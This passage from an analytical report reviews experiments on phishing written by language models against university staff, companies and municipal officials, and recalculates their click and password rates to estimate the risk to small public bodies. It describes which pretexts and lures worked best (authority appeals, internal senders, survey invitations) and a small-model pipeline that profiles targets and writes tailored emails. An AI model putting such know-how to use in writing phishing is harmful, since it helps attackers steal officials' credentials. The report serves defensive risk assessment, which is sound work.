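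According to SC Media, one of the presenters said that personalisation in the second stage raised the AI's click rate to as much as 60% in the first engagement. Only five people were in that stage, so 60% means three of them. All five had already fallen for a phishing email, so they were presumably more likely than their colleagues to fall for another, whoever wrote it. The higher rate therefore can't be credited to personalisation.

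SC Media also reports that up to 80% of people went on to fill in a form. Evidence about what people do after clicking is rare, but the second-stage groups had two to ten people each, so this result shows only that some of those who clicked also handed over information.

The accounts disagree about who the recipients were. SC Media calls them volunteers. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, says they were more than 200 colleagues of the researchers. *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a news report that also refers to colleagues. The researchers' slides describe more than 100 targets in authorised simulated phishing exercises. The AI emails alone went to 152 people in the first stage, and if the human emails went to different people, the total was 304.

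The disagreement matters because unsuspecting employees of a government agency would be officials at their ordinary work, while volunteers would be closer to the participants in the university trials. The term "simulated phishing exercises" fits unsuspecting employees better, but the slides do not identify the organisations.

According to the report that Schneier quotes, insiders created both kinds of email. They knew how people in that office write to one another, which an outsider would have to guess. A model might therefore help an outsider more than it helped this red team, or its emails might do worse without an insider to edit them. Schneier, who later co-authored both trials by Heiding and colleagues, worried less about the emails being equal in quality than about how many a model could produce.

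### Contests run by security firms

Two companies compared ChatGPT with their own specialists in 2023, in tests with far more recipients. Stephanie Carruthers led the test at IBM. She works for X-Force Red, a team that clients hire to attack them, and got a convincing email from the model with five prompts. According to VentureBeat's *IBM X-Force pits ChatGPT against humans*, her colleagues meanwhile researched the target organisation through LinkedIn, employee reviews and its blog, where they found a post about a new wellness programme for staff.

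The emails went to about 1,600 people at a healthcare organisation. The ABA Banking Journal reports click rates of 14% for the human-written emails, which took about 16 hours of work, and 11% for ChatGPT's, which took five minutes. In this report's terms, the model had a relative uplift of 0.8 and an absolute uplift of −3 points against an expert baseline. If half of the recipients got each kind of email, the 95% interval for the human lead runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so humans probably did better, but a tie is not quite excluded.

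The research gave the human team an advantage, though it is unclear whether either side practised spear phishing in the strict sense. A wellness programme concerns everyone at the organisation, so an email about it could go unchanged to all of them, much like the research offer that Heiding and colleagues sent to their expert group. In both tests, the human writers chose a subject that suited a whole group.

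Professional attackers who researched their target for hours got 14% of a healthcare workforce to click, while a single hand-written email got clicks from 54% of the university volunteers in 2024 and at least 69% of those in 2023. The emails and audiences were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of volunteering, but it does make the volunteers' 54% hard to treat as a forecast for people at work.

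Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, ran the largest of these tests. TechRepublic's *Humans are still better at creating phishing emails than AI* reports that the company sent simulated phishing emails to 53,127 users in 100 countries, some designed by its human specialists and some by ChatGPT. The human-designed emails were more effective, though the article describes the gap as closing. Chance is a minor concern in a sample that large. A bigger concern is that the recipients evidently had access to Hoxhunt's training tools, since they could report an email with the company's own reporting button, which it counted as a successful outcome. A municipality that has never bought such training might see more clicks on both kinds of email, and the test doesn't show whether the gap between them would be the same.

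Both firms have a commercial interest in the result. IBM's clients pay for human red teams, and a narrow human win over a fast-improving machine makes those teams look good. Hoxhunt benefits when customers worry about AI phishing, so one would not expect it to invent a human win, although the message that the gap is closing suits it well. The age of the tests is a more serious limitation. Both firms tested the ChatGPT of 2023, and a human lead over that model is poor evidence about the much stronger models attackers can use now.

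## Field experiments on whole workforces

Three research teams have tested model-written phishing on employees, in simulated exercises at two public universities and three private companies. All three published counts detailed enough for others to recalculate the results. Only Czybik and colleagues had a model write a separate message for each recipient. The other two teams tested templates, sending each one to many people.

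### Four kinds of message at Braunschweig

The German trial covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The 3,731 employees without public information could receive only a generic message, and the experimenters randomly assigned them either one written by a person or one written by a model.

From the 4,010 people with public information, the researchers picked 100 at random for manual spear phishing. They sorted the remaining 3,910 into three roughly equal groups by profile length and chose 200 at random from each group to get a generic message instead. That left 3,310 people for automated spear phishing. The 600 people who got the generic message could have received a tailored one, so they are the main comparison group for measuring the effect of tailoring.

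Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote the automated messages for about three cents each. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) pulled facts from web pages, DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) turned them into profiles, and Phi-4 (14 billion) chose a false sender and wrote the email. The false senders were outsiders with academic business, such as conference organisers and training providers. The team read every message before sending it and removed four.

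A senior researcher wrote the human spear phishing messages, spending five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. The team chose the AI generic message, an invitation to a survey on the university's internal communication, from three drafts by GPT-4o. The human generic message was a password-reset scam adapted from the university's earlier training.

| Message | People with public information | People without | Everyone |
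|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | none sent | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Human spear phishing | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | none sent | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| AI generic | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) |
| Human generic | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) |

These rates are clicks divided by messages delivered, whereas the paper's 10.0% for automated spear phishing is a share of messages sent. The paper also uses messages sent for the 600 controls, reporting rates of 6.0% and 4.7%. The rates per message delivered are 6.8% and 4.9%.

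The expert's lead over the model is unlikely to be due to chance. With 99 recipients, the expert's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, and even 17% is well above the model's rate. But the result comes from only one person, and another specialist might have done better or worse with seven minutes per target.

### Recalculating the headline

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. Dividing the rate for all tailored messages (354 of 3,276) by the rate for all generic ones (144 of 3,653) gives the same figure. The 354 includes 24 people who clicked on emails written by the expert, not by a model. Without them the ratio is 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, opens by calling the AI emails three times as effective but later gives the figure as 2.4. The second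 figure is probably 10.0% divided by 4.1%.

A larger problem than these discrepancies is that tailored and generic messages mostly went to different groups of employees. Every tailored message went to someone with public information, while 85% of the delivered generic messages went to people without any. People without public information clicked on generic messages less often than people with it (3.6% against 5.9%). Some of those without it may hardly use their university email, and messages to them also failed to arrive more often. The headline ratio therefore reflects both the effect of tailoring and the difference between the two groups.

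Comparison with the 600 controls avoids the mixture, because people with public information were randomly assigned a tailored or a generic message. Among these people, the model's tailored messages had a relative uplift of 1.5 over the AI generic message (95% interval 0.96 to 2.4) and 2.1 over the human generic message (1.2 to 3.5). Against both generic messages together, the relative uplift was 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5) and the absolute uplift was 4.5 percentage points (about 2 to 7).

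Tailoring accounts for about 205 of the 330 clicks under the headline comparison and about 144 under the like-for-like comparison. In its summary of the attack's economics, the paper applies the 2.74 figure specifically to users with public information, but its own counts give a figure of 1.8 for that group.

The comparison with the AI generic message is borderline. If the two messages worked equally well, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. The result also depends on whether clicks are counted per message delivered or per message sent. The university's systems delivered 96% of the tailored messages but only 88% of the AI generic ones, even though both sets of recipients came from the same random draw. Dead addresses can't easily explain a difference that large, so something else probably stopped part of the generic mailing. Counting clicks per message sent avoids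 this problem and gives a ratio of 1.7, with an interval from just above 1 to 2.6. Tailoring probably beat the generic survey invitation, but by much less than the headline figure.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from using a single text for each generic baseline. A different text could have done much better or worse. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations, found that success varies substantially with the scenario. At Braunschweig, two password-reset emails in 2024 had drawn clicks from 5.3% of the academic staff and 7.0% of other employees. The human-written generic message copied their style and had a click rate of 4.1%. The researchers suggest that staff may have learned to recognise the pattern. If so, a less familiar generic email would have narrowed the gap.

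In the AI comparison, the generic and tailored messages also came from different models. GPT-4o wrote the generic message, with researchers choosing the best of three drafts, while much smaller models wrote the tailored ones unaided. A stronger model would probably have tailored better, in which case the ratio of 1.5 understates what tailoring adds. The researchers had in mind an attacker who must use small models for secrecy, and that attacker would face roughly the choice that the experiment measured.

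For the 12-person town hall, the correction changes the estimate for a generic mailing more than the estimate for a tailored one. If public information is available about all 12 people and they behave like the Braunschweig staff, a generic mailing has a 51% chance of getting at least one click and a tailored one has a 73% chance. The uncorrected rates gave 39% and 72%.

A smaller study supports this finding. For a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) built a similar system that starts from an email address, and found that its personalised emails drew substantially more clicks than a traditional generic email, even among technically aware recipients.

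### Why the longest profiles did worst

At Braunschweig, people with the longest profiles clicked on tailored messages about half as often as everyone else. This is surprising because one would expect more information about a target to make for a better email. The researchers measured profile length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Profile length | Tailored by the model | Generic, both kinds | Relative uplift (95% interval) |
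|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 (1.2 to 4.3) |
| 477 to 656 tokens | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| More than 656 tokens | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.2) |

The experiment found no clear benefit from tailoring for people with long profiles, while the benefit for those with short profiles was close to the paper's headline result.

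Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the emails. They argue that when the model has only a few facts, it copies them almost word for word, which keeps the message short and specific, but when it has many, it drifts away from them.

Their measurements support the first half of this argument better than the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the source text and the profile was below about 0.4 for 60% of people with short profiles, and below about 0.2 for 60% of people with long ones. But the emails differed very little. The typical email reused 17% of a long profile and 18% of a short or medium one. Because this measure divides by the length of the profile, the emails to people with long profiles may even have contained more personal material, since 17% of 700 tokens is 119 and 18% of 400 is 72. The share of emails with almost no overlap in main vocabulary was 70% for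 long profiles, 62% for medium and 65% for short. These differences seem too small to halve the click rate.

In the control group, 10 of 183 people with long profiles clicked on a generic message, the same number as among people with short profiles. This is evidence against the idea that people with long profiles were more careful, but with only ten clicks in each group, a real difference in caution could easily have gone unnoticed.

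Caution about particular kinds of email would fit the numbers better. Long profiles probably belong mostly to established academics, who get a steady stream of dubious conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. The model's false senders were mostly conference organisers, training providers and would-be collaborators. A professor might delete emails from such senders but still fall for a fake password-reset email. The researchers could not check this because they had no demographic data on the recipients. Some profiles may also have been long because they merged two people with similar names.

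Other evidence suggests that information helps when the writer can use it. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, added detail made emails more convincing, but participants had supplied the facts themselves. The same paper describes an earlier experiment, SpearSim, in which phishing writers who had more information about a target deceived more recipients than those who had little. The Braunschweig expert used the same public sources as the model, and 24% of recipients clicked.

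Czybik and colleagues conclude that extensive public information is not necessarily a vulnerability. That is a reasonable reading of how 14-billion-parameter models performed, but it would be a poor basis for a public body's policy on what to publish, because a model that makes better use of a long profile could reverse the pattern.

### Warnings, small models and filters

The researchers regard their click rates as a lower bound, and BIFOLD says the true effect is probably larger. Advance warning and training held clicks down. A week before the first message, every employee got an email announcing the exercise, with links to training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The university also trains its staff regularly. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

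The measured click rate is a lower bound, but the measured uplift may still be too high. The warning went to everyone, and it may have protected people better against a familiar password reset than against an invitation that mentioned their work. If it prevented half of the generic clicks but only a quarter of the tailored ones, it raised the ratio of tailored to generic clicks by half. If it prevented equal shares of both, the ratio stayed the same. Only an experiment with both warned and unwarned staff could distinguish these cases.

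The case for a higher uplift from better models is stronger. The models at Braunschweig were small even for their time, and those available at the end of 2026 are far more capable. Better models could exceed the expert's 24.2%, which the researchers treat as an upper bound, because a model could put more than seven minutes' worth of effort into each person. But in a simulated phishing exercise at a professional services firm, reported in a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Brachten, 2025), emails by GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly in their results. Both write more polished prose than the models at Braunschweig, so the finding may only mean that extra capability stops helping once the writing is good enough for the task.

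Spam filtering has the opposite effect, because the university had put the sending server on its filter's list of trusted senders. Czybik and colleagues report a test in which the university's filter and threat-management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. They do not explain how they ran the test, and the result would mean little if the server was still on the trusted list.

Other researchers have had more trouble getting their test emails delivered. When Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, set up an exercise for a small company, Gmail sent their emails to the junk folder and other providers blocked them. Google also blocked the linked page until the researchers reported it as harmless. The unknown server and new web domain, rather than the wording, may well have caused the emails to be stopped. A language model does not improve a server's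 reputation, so an attacker's real success rate per message sent could be well below 10%, with or without tailoring.

### Nine thousand employees in Texas

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing messages written by GPT-4 with those written by a communications professional, testing them on 9,129 employees of a large public university in Texas. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the organisation, usually one the attacker has stolen. The university had recently suffered such an attack, which affected seven accounts and took staff more than 2,000 hours to deal with. The simulated messages bypassed the mail filters and appeared to come from internal addresses.

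The two writers each wrote one email for each of three scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks an employee to fill in a form about professional development. In another, the university invites staff to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse. In the third, an unknown colleague offers the employee a job. Each employee received one of the six emails.

| Scenario | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
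|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Professional | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Professional | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Professional | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All three | Professional | 4,652 | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

The percentages are shares of all recipients, including those who never opened the email. Overall, GPT-4 had a relative uplift of 1.1 and an absolute uplift of 1.2 percentage points over the professional. The paper marks this difference in clicks as statistically significant, but its test statistic, 1.84, is below the usual cut-off of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 2.5 points.

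The eclipse email accounts for all of that lead. Without it, the professional's click rate is 13.1% and GPT-4's is 13.0%. The 3.7-point advantage within the eclipse scenario is too large to attribute to chance, but it compares only one text with another. If the professional had written five eclipse emails, some might have beaten GPT-4's. The texts also weren't fully independent. The researchers adjusted the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personalisation and urgency, which made a tie more likely. The result shows that GPT-4 could phrase a given pretext about as well as a professional, but not which of them would have found the better pretext. The Braunschweig expert, by contrast, was free to choose what to say about each target.

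None of this was spear phishing as this report defines it, because the writers were asked for a "generic" email and software filled in details such as names. The supervisor's request still drew clicks from more than a fifth of the staff, nearly as high a rate as for the expert's individually written emails at Braunschweig. The internal address was one reason. On average, the 34 people who entered data and then answered a questionnaire rated their agreement that the address had influenced them at 4.77 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for urgency. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day.

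The university's public organisation chart showed whom each employee reports to. Matching employees with their supervisors can be done in a spreadsheet, so part of the gain that people attribute to AI research on individual targets may be available without AI. An outsider without a stolen account could not count on the same trust.

Students in university jobs made up 35% of the recipients and had the highest click rate of the larger groups, at 14.1%. Leaving them out lowers the overall click rate from 11.5% to 10.2%, so the result does not depend on them. Faculty and researchers clicked at 11.6%, administrators and leaders at 11.0%, and finance staff at 12.9%. The 201 people in IT and information security did no better than the rest. Of these, 27 clicked (13.4%) and ten entered data.

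### One email per company

Weinz and colleagues tested model-written emails at three companies in Central Europe in the spring of 2024. For each company, they gave the free version of ChatGPT public material, such as press releases, LinkedIn posts and employee reviews of the company, and had it write an invitation to a staff survey on a subject the company cared about. All recipients at a company got the same invitation, so it counts as generic phishing. Other employees got an email written by the researchers, which claimed that their account was blocked until they set up a second login check.

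| Company | Message | Sent | Visited the page | Submitted a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, 50 to 250 staff | Blocked account | 21 | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
| | AI survey invitation | 18 | 8 (44%) | 3 (17%) |
| Finance, about 1,500 staff | Blocked account | 567 | 12 (2.1%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| | AI survey invitation | 589 | 125 (21.2%) | 59 (10.0%) |
| Manufacturing, over 30,000 staff | Blocked account | 17,751 | 936 (5.3%) | 531 (3.0%) |
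| | AI survey invitation | 17,753 | 499 (2.8%) | 243 (1.4%) |

The table gives visits and passwords as shares of messages sent. The paper itself divides by messages opened, which gives 31.5% for visits at the finance company. Czybik and colleagues cite this result as click rates above 30%, next to their own 10%. On the same basis, the survey invitation did about twice as well as individual tailoring, not three times as well as the two figures suggest, and this was at one company out of three.

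The relative uplift in visits was 10 at the finance company and 0.5 at the manufacturer. Weinz and colleagues chose not to test these differences statistically because the two emails differed in pretext as well as writer. They suggest that staff at the finance company already used a second login check, so they had no reason to believe an email telling them to set one up. A weak baseline would then explain much of the tenfold difference. The manufacturer's staff were spread around the world, so one survey topic may have meant little to most of them, while a blocked account would worry almost anyone. Pooling the three companies would hide these differences because 97% of the messages went to the manufacturer.

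The hospitality company is the closest in size to a small public body, but its 39 emails in the table are too few for a reliable rate. Its employees' responses are more informative. The company had never run a phishing exercise and had no IT department of its own. It received 60 emails, counting a third version that used a QR code, and 11 employees asked the people in charge of IT whether theirs was genuine.

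At the two larger companies, staff reported the survey invitation less often than the blocked-account email. They reported 31% of the invitations sent and 43% of the blocked-account emails at the finance company, and 9% and 17% at the manufacturer. An email that makes no threats seems to arouse less suspicion even among people who don't fall for it, which gives the security team less warning.

### From clicks to passwords

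The Braunschweig experiment recorded only clicks, and kept them anonymous because the staff council insisted. The other two experiments followed people to the page behind the link, so they can help show whether extra clicks lead to more stolen passwords.

The writer made almost no difference at this step. In Texas, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data, whether GPT-4 or the professional had written the email. The rate varied widely with the pretext, from about half for the supervisor's request to 39% for the eclipse glasses and 23% for the job offer. Because the supervisor's request also drew 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer, it led 10 times as many people to enter data.

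At the manufacturer in the study by Weinz and colleagues, 57% of people who reached the login page from the blocked-account email submitted a password, compared with 49% of those who came from the survey invitation. People expect a login page after reading that their account is blocked, but it is a little odd at the start of a survey. At the finance company, the survey invitation drew ten times as many visits as the blocked-account email but only about six times as many passwords.

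Brachten found that emails tailored to the organisation or to the individual both outperformed the firm's earlier generic exercises, but more people completed the requested action when the email was tailored to the organisation. Brachten suggests that very personal messages sometimes arouse suspicion. The comparison with the earlier exercises is weaker because staff and circumstances change, whereas both kinds of tailored email were sent in the same campaign.

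The automated emails at Braunschweig were mostly invitations, and the generic human-written message was a password reset. If people who clicked on each type of email had submitted passwords at the rates seen at the manufacturer, the relative uplift would have been about 1.8 for passwords, compared with 2.1 for clicks.

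## Whether the results carry over to officials and understaffed public bodies

The large experiments in Braunschweig and Texas took place at public universities, so in a sense they tested officials, but a councillor, a minister's aide or a town clerk may not respond as a lecturer does. Searches of research papers, news and the wider web in December 2026 found no published trial that sent tailored, model-written messages to elected officials or municipal staff. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work on politicians and celebrities as isolated demonstrations. Hazell never sent the emails he prepared for members of parliament, and accounts of the Singapore exercise differ on whether its recipients were government employees.

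Research on ordinary phishing is narrow too. *Different Seas Different Phishes* notes that most studies of simulated phishing cover one organisation and that some academics run their experiments only at universities. An estimate for officials therefore has to start from the few tests of ordinary phishing on them, then account for what tailoring by a model would add.

### Officials and ordinary phishing

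Some officials are very easy to deceive without any help from AI. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers sent two generic phishing emails as a test to the employees of one of the 15 largest municipalities in the Netherlands, with the same text for everyone. The first, sent in October 2021 when almost everyone was working from home, told them to update Microsoft Teams before the end of the week or lose access to it. The second, sent in March 2022, offered leftover credit for an end-of-year gift. Both emails linked to a page that asked for a user name and password.

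The University of York's *Simulated phishing exercise* (2024) describes a milder result for a fake security alert from Google.

| Exercise | Recipients | Clicked | Entered a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch municipality, Teams update | 1,437 | 35.6% | 28.3% |
| Dutch municipality, gift credit | 1,437 | 36.2% | 20.7% |
| University of York, Google alert | about 350 | 15% | about 3% |

More than a third of the municipality's staff clicked, even though it had announced the test emails on its intranet two weeks earlier. That is nearly nine times the rate for the human-written generic message at Braunschweig. Few of the municipal employees had received phishing training, whereas Braunschweig trains its staff regularly. The Teams email also looked like a routine notice about a program that everyone needed that week. Whatever the causes, the gap between these two generic emails is far larger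 than the gap between generic and tailored emails at Braunschweig, so working for a public body is a poor predictor of how likely someone is to click.

A high baseline also limits the relative uplift. If 36% of staff click on a generic email, even a tailored email that fooled every recipient would have a relative uplift of only 2.8, so the ratio of 4.5 from the trial with university volunteers could not occur there.

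The Dutch researchers compared employees by gender, age, contract and length of service, but not by job. Employees between 40 and 70 were more likely than average to fall for the first email, but age made no significant difference to the second. In Texas, click rates differed little between occupations. There is no good evidence yet that clerks are easier or harder to deceive than managers.

Researchers know more about which lures work. Koddebusch compared four kinds of persuasion in the 3,452 emails sent to German municipal officials. Appeals to authority worked best, followed by urgency, a promised benefit and a warning of danger. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), a long-running study of awareness training, also found authority the most effective. An attacker can invoke authority without knowing anything about the recipient. A message that claims to come from the mayor's office needs only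 one name from the town's website, and the same message can be used on every employee.

Koddebusch also found that susceptibility depended on how domain-specific the attack was. Attackers may therefore still benefit from tailoring, though perhaps to the kind of office rather than to the person. This would fit with Brachten's finding in favour of tailoring to the organisation.

Evidence on elected politicians is even more limited. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, secretly tested its members and their staff with emails that appeared to come from the parliamentary administration. According to heise online's *IT security*, many recipients forwarded the emails to a reporting office or called the IT hotline. Others clicked, and the security department urged them to change their passwords. The article gives no click rates and does not mention AI, so it provides no evidence about uplift.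 It does show that a parliament can run such a test on its own members. If half of them had received a tailored message instead, the test would have provided the missing comparison.

### What is different about an official's inbox

The best reason to expect a larger effect in public bodies is that attackers can find information about nearly everyone who works there. At Braunschweig, tailoring raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points among the 52% of employees with public information, or 2.3 points across the whole workforce. If a council published the names and duties of all its staff, and they responded in the same way, tailoring would raise the click rate across the whole council by the full 4.5 points. The argument is weaker for prominent politicians, because tailoring helped least against the Braunschweig employees with the longest profiles.

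The effect of officials' duty to answer strangers is harder to assess. It probably makes them more likely to open a tailored email from an unknown engineer, but it also makes generic emails work better. Without doing any research, an attacker could send any council a complaint about a pothole with a link to photographs, and a clerk would have to look at it. If both click rates rise by the same proportion, the absolute uplift grows and the relative uplift stays the same. On the other hand, a clerk who deals with contractors all day might believe a proposal from an outsider, the usual pretext at Braunschweig, more readily than a professor would.

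Senior politicians often don't read their own email. An aide who handles hundreds of messages from the public may be practised at spotting odd ones, and personal details chosen to flatter the politician may have little effect on the aide. But the aide may also be unable to check those details. If an email mentions a conversation at a dinner last month, the aide can only ask the politician or guess whether it took place. Each additional reader also adds a person who might click and an account worth stealing. When attackers broke into accounts at the British Parliament in 2017, the compromised accounts in members' constituency offices belonged to six MPs and ten of their staff, according to the UK Parliament's *Update following cyber security incident* (2017).

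Many politicians also do some of their work outside the systems that their institution protects. Steiner explains in *Signal attacks* why the Bundestag cannot simply impose one secure system. Its administration controls its own IT, but members may use their own, and the parliamentary groups run separate systems. A party is a private association and may not use services from federal authorities. Friedrich Merz is chancellor, party leader, member of parliament and a board member of his local party association, and different rules apply to each role. Steiner writes that, in practice, politicians often fall back on a private device.

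A private account may lack the institution's filter and reporting button, and nobody in the security department will see an unusual login. Both generic and tailored attacks are therefore more likely to succeed, though generic ones might benefit more because filters are best at stopping those. An exercise run on official accounts, as in the Bundestag, would miss this part of the risk.

### The chance of at least one click

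The figures for the 12-person town hall come from a general formula. If each of *n* employees gets one message and clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(at least one click) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Click rate per person | Office of 10 | Office of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 91% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 36% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Even in an office of 60, the better message makes little difference. If staff behave like those of the Dutch municipality, a generic email is almost certain to get at least one click, however small the office is, so a model can add almost nothing to the attacker's chance of getting one.

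An attacker who needs a password succeeds less often than one who needs only a click. In Texas, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data. Applying that share to both click rates gives 1.8% and 4.4% per person. The chance of at least one stolen password then rises from 16% to 36% in the office of 10 and from 66% to 93% in the office of 60. The rarer the outcome an attacker needs, the larger the organisation in which better messages still make a difference. Counting only clicks therefore wrongly suggests that a medium-sized town hall would almost certainly be compromised whether or not the messages improved.

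The formula assumes that colleagues click independently, which usually makes its figures too high. Colleagues ask one another about strange emails, have had the same training or none, and use the same filter. Offices therefore differ from one another more than the formula allows. For example, if the click rate is 2% in half of all 10-person offices and 18% in the other half, the average rate is 10%. The chance of at least one click is then 18% in the careful offices and 86% in the others. These average 52%, while the formula gives 65%.

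Clicks within an office may be closer to independent when messages are tailored than when they are generic. If ten people get the same fake notice about a full mailbox, the first to recognise it can tell the other nine exactly what to delete. If each gets a different email, that person can only give a vaguer warning. This would give tailoring an advantage that click rates measured one person at a time cannot show. The published trials give no figures on how clicks cluster within offices, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

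### After the click in a small office

If Ruth Alder clicks the link to the footbridge drawing and types in her password, the damage depends largely on how soon someone notices. In a small public body, that may depend on Alder herself.

A town of 4,000 people probably relies on whatever email filter its provider supplies. The trials provide little evidence of how well these filters work, because most trials arranged for their messages to get through.

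Reporting is the next chance to limit the damage. In the Dutch municipality, 169 of the 1,437 employees (11.8%) told the IT service desk about the Teams email. They had to contact the desk themselves because there was no button for reporting it. The 406 employees who had entered a password were the least likely to report the email, although their reports mattered most. Only 32 of them did so. Some of those reports came from people who had clicked and then learned that the email was a test, which the victim of a real attack would not learn. Excluding everyone who clicked, 108 employees (7.5%) recognised and reported the email.

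Small offices are less likely to have anyone report a phishing email, just as they are less likely to have anyone click on one, because they have fewer people. At a reporting rate of 7.5%, the chance that at least one person reports the email is 54% in an office of 10 and 99% in an office of 60. But even a large organisation can receive no reports. In another exercise, the University of York sent 650 people an email that asked them to activate an account, and nobody reported it to the IT department. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

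How quickly a public body detects an attack also matters. In the second Dutch test, 59% of those who clicked did so between six and nine in the morning. A town that pays a contractor to look after its computers two afternoons a week might not find out until the attacker had been reading its email for days.

Multi-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code on the user's phone, can stop an attacker who has only a password. It is probably the most valuable protection for someone like Alder, because it does not require her to notice anything. But some attacks capture the code as well, and a second login check does not help when the victim makes the payment herself. SIDN's *Governments are prime targets for phishing & CEO fraud* describes how an employee of the city of Alkmaar in the Netherlands transferred €236,000 to a fraudster posing as a council executive. A rule requiring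 someone to confirm urgent payments by phone would have helped there.

Someone then has to lock the account, find out what the attacker read or changed, and warn anyone who received email from it. After the attack on the Texas university that preceded its experiment, staff spent nearly 300 hours on each stolen account. The hours are not proportional to the size of the attack, and a single account in a town hall might need far less. But 300 hours is more than seven weeks of full-time work, and perhaps nobody in the office has the skills to do it.

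### What training achieves

Public bodies commonly respond to phishing by training their staff. Between its two tests, the Dutch municipality invited 332 randomly chosen employees to take a four-minute online lesson, but only 92 took it. They clicked on the second email less often than the people who ignored the invitation (30% against 38%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and people who volunteer for a lesson may be more careful anyway.

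A fairer test compares everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't, because the invitations were random. Calculated from the published counts, the click rates on the second email were 36.1% for invited employees and 36.2% for the others. The difference is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so a small benefit is possible, but offering a voluntary lesson clearly did not solve the problem.

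Erhardt's *IT-Security-Awareness und Phishing-Simulation für eine Stadtverwaltung* reports that participation was also low in the German city of Friedrichshafen in 2024, where the online course was ageing and staff complained about the phishing tests.

Measures that do not depend on volunteers have done better. In a trial with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry, Baillon, De Bruin and Emirmahmutoglu tested written information about phishing, a simulated attack, and the two together. The information and the simulated attack each substantially reduced the share of employees who gave away their password in a later test, and combining them worked no better than either alone. This is somewhat encouraging for small public bodies, since information is the cheapest measure they can provide.

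The benefit may not last, though. *Falling and failing (to learn)* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide experiment with small and medium-sized firms, which is probably the most useful recent trial for judging a small town hall. OECD OPSI's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs* gives results from what is very likely the same experiment, since both concern phishing drills in small firms and look at attitudes to risk. One month after a drill, 9.9% of the people who had been through it clicked on a test email, compared with 19.8% of those who had not. After two and a half or three and a half months, the drill had no significant effect.

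If a drill also halved the click rate in an office of 10, from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one click would fall from 65% to 40%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the office would need a new drill every month or so to maintain it. *Spotlight on Phishing* offers some support for continued drills, as employees in that study clicked less often in later phases of a long programme. However, such a programme needs staff to run it, which an understaffed body finds hardest to provide.

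These trials used ordinary phishing emails. Like the advance warning at Braunschweig, training may protect people less well against tailored messages than against ordinary ones. If so, training would make a public body safer but raise a model's measured relative uplift.

### Money, staff and outside help

Deloitte (2026) surveyed the chief information security officers of all 50 US states and two territories. It found that 63% were "not very confident" that local governments and public universities could protect public data, up from 35% in 2022. Only 26% were very or extremely confident about their own state's systems, down from 48%. About eight respondents (16%) reported budget cuts, whereas none had in 2024.

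These opinions come from people one level up, who may see only the towns that call for help, and none of the figures measures how many security staff a town hall has. The opinions do agree with other accounts. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) covers a joint report by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, and the contractor GDIT. The joint report lists unreliable funding and the thinner resources of smaller jurisdictions among the main concerns.

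A small town can make up for missing staff if someone else monitors its systems. The full study by Deloitte and NASCIO reports that some states are taking on more of this work, but from very different starting points. SecureWorld's *State CIOs, CISOs Issue Distress Signal on AI, Limited Resources* quotes one security chief who expects to offer monitoring to counties, municipalities and schools within four years, and another whose state has no monitoring centre of its own.

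Federal help for state and local governments has become less certain. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives them warnings and security services, has lost its federal funding. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reported in June that a bill by Senator Mark Warner would restore the money. In November, *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), from the National Association of Counties (NACo), described the group as still adapting to the loss.

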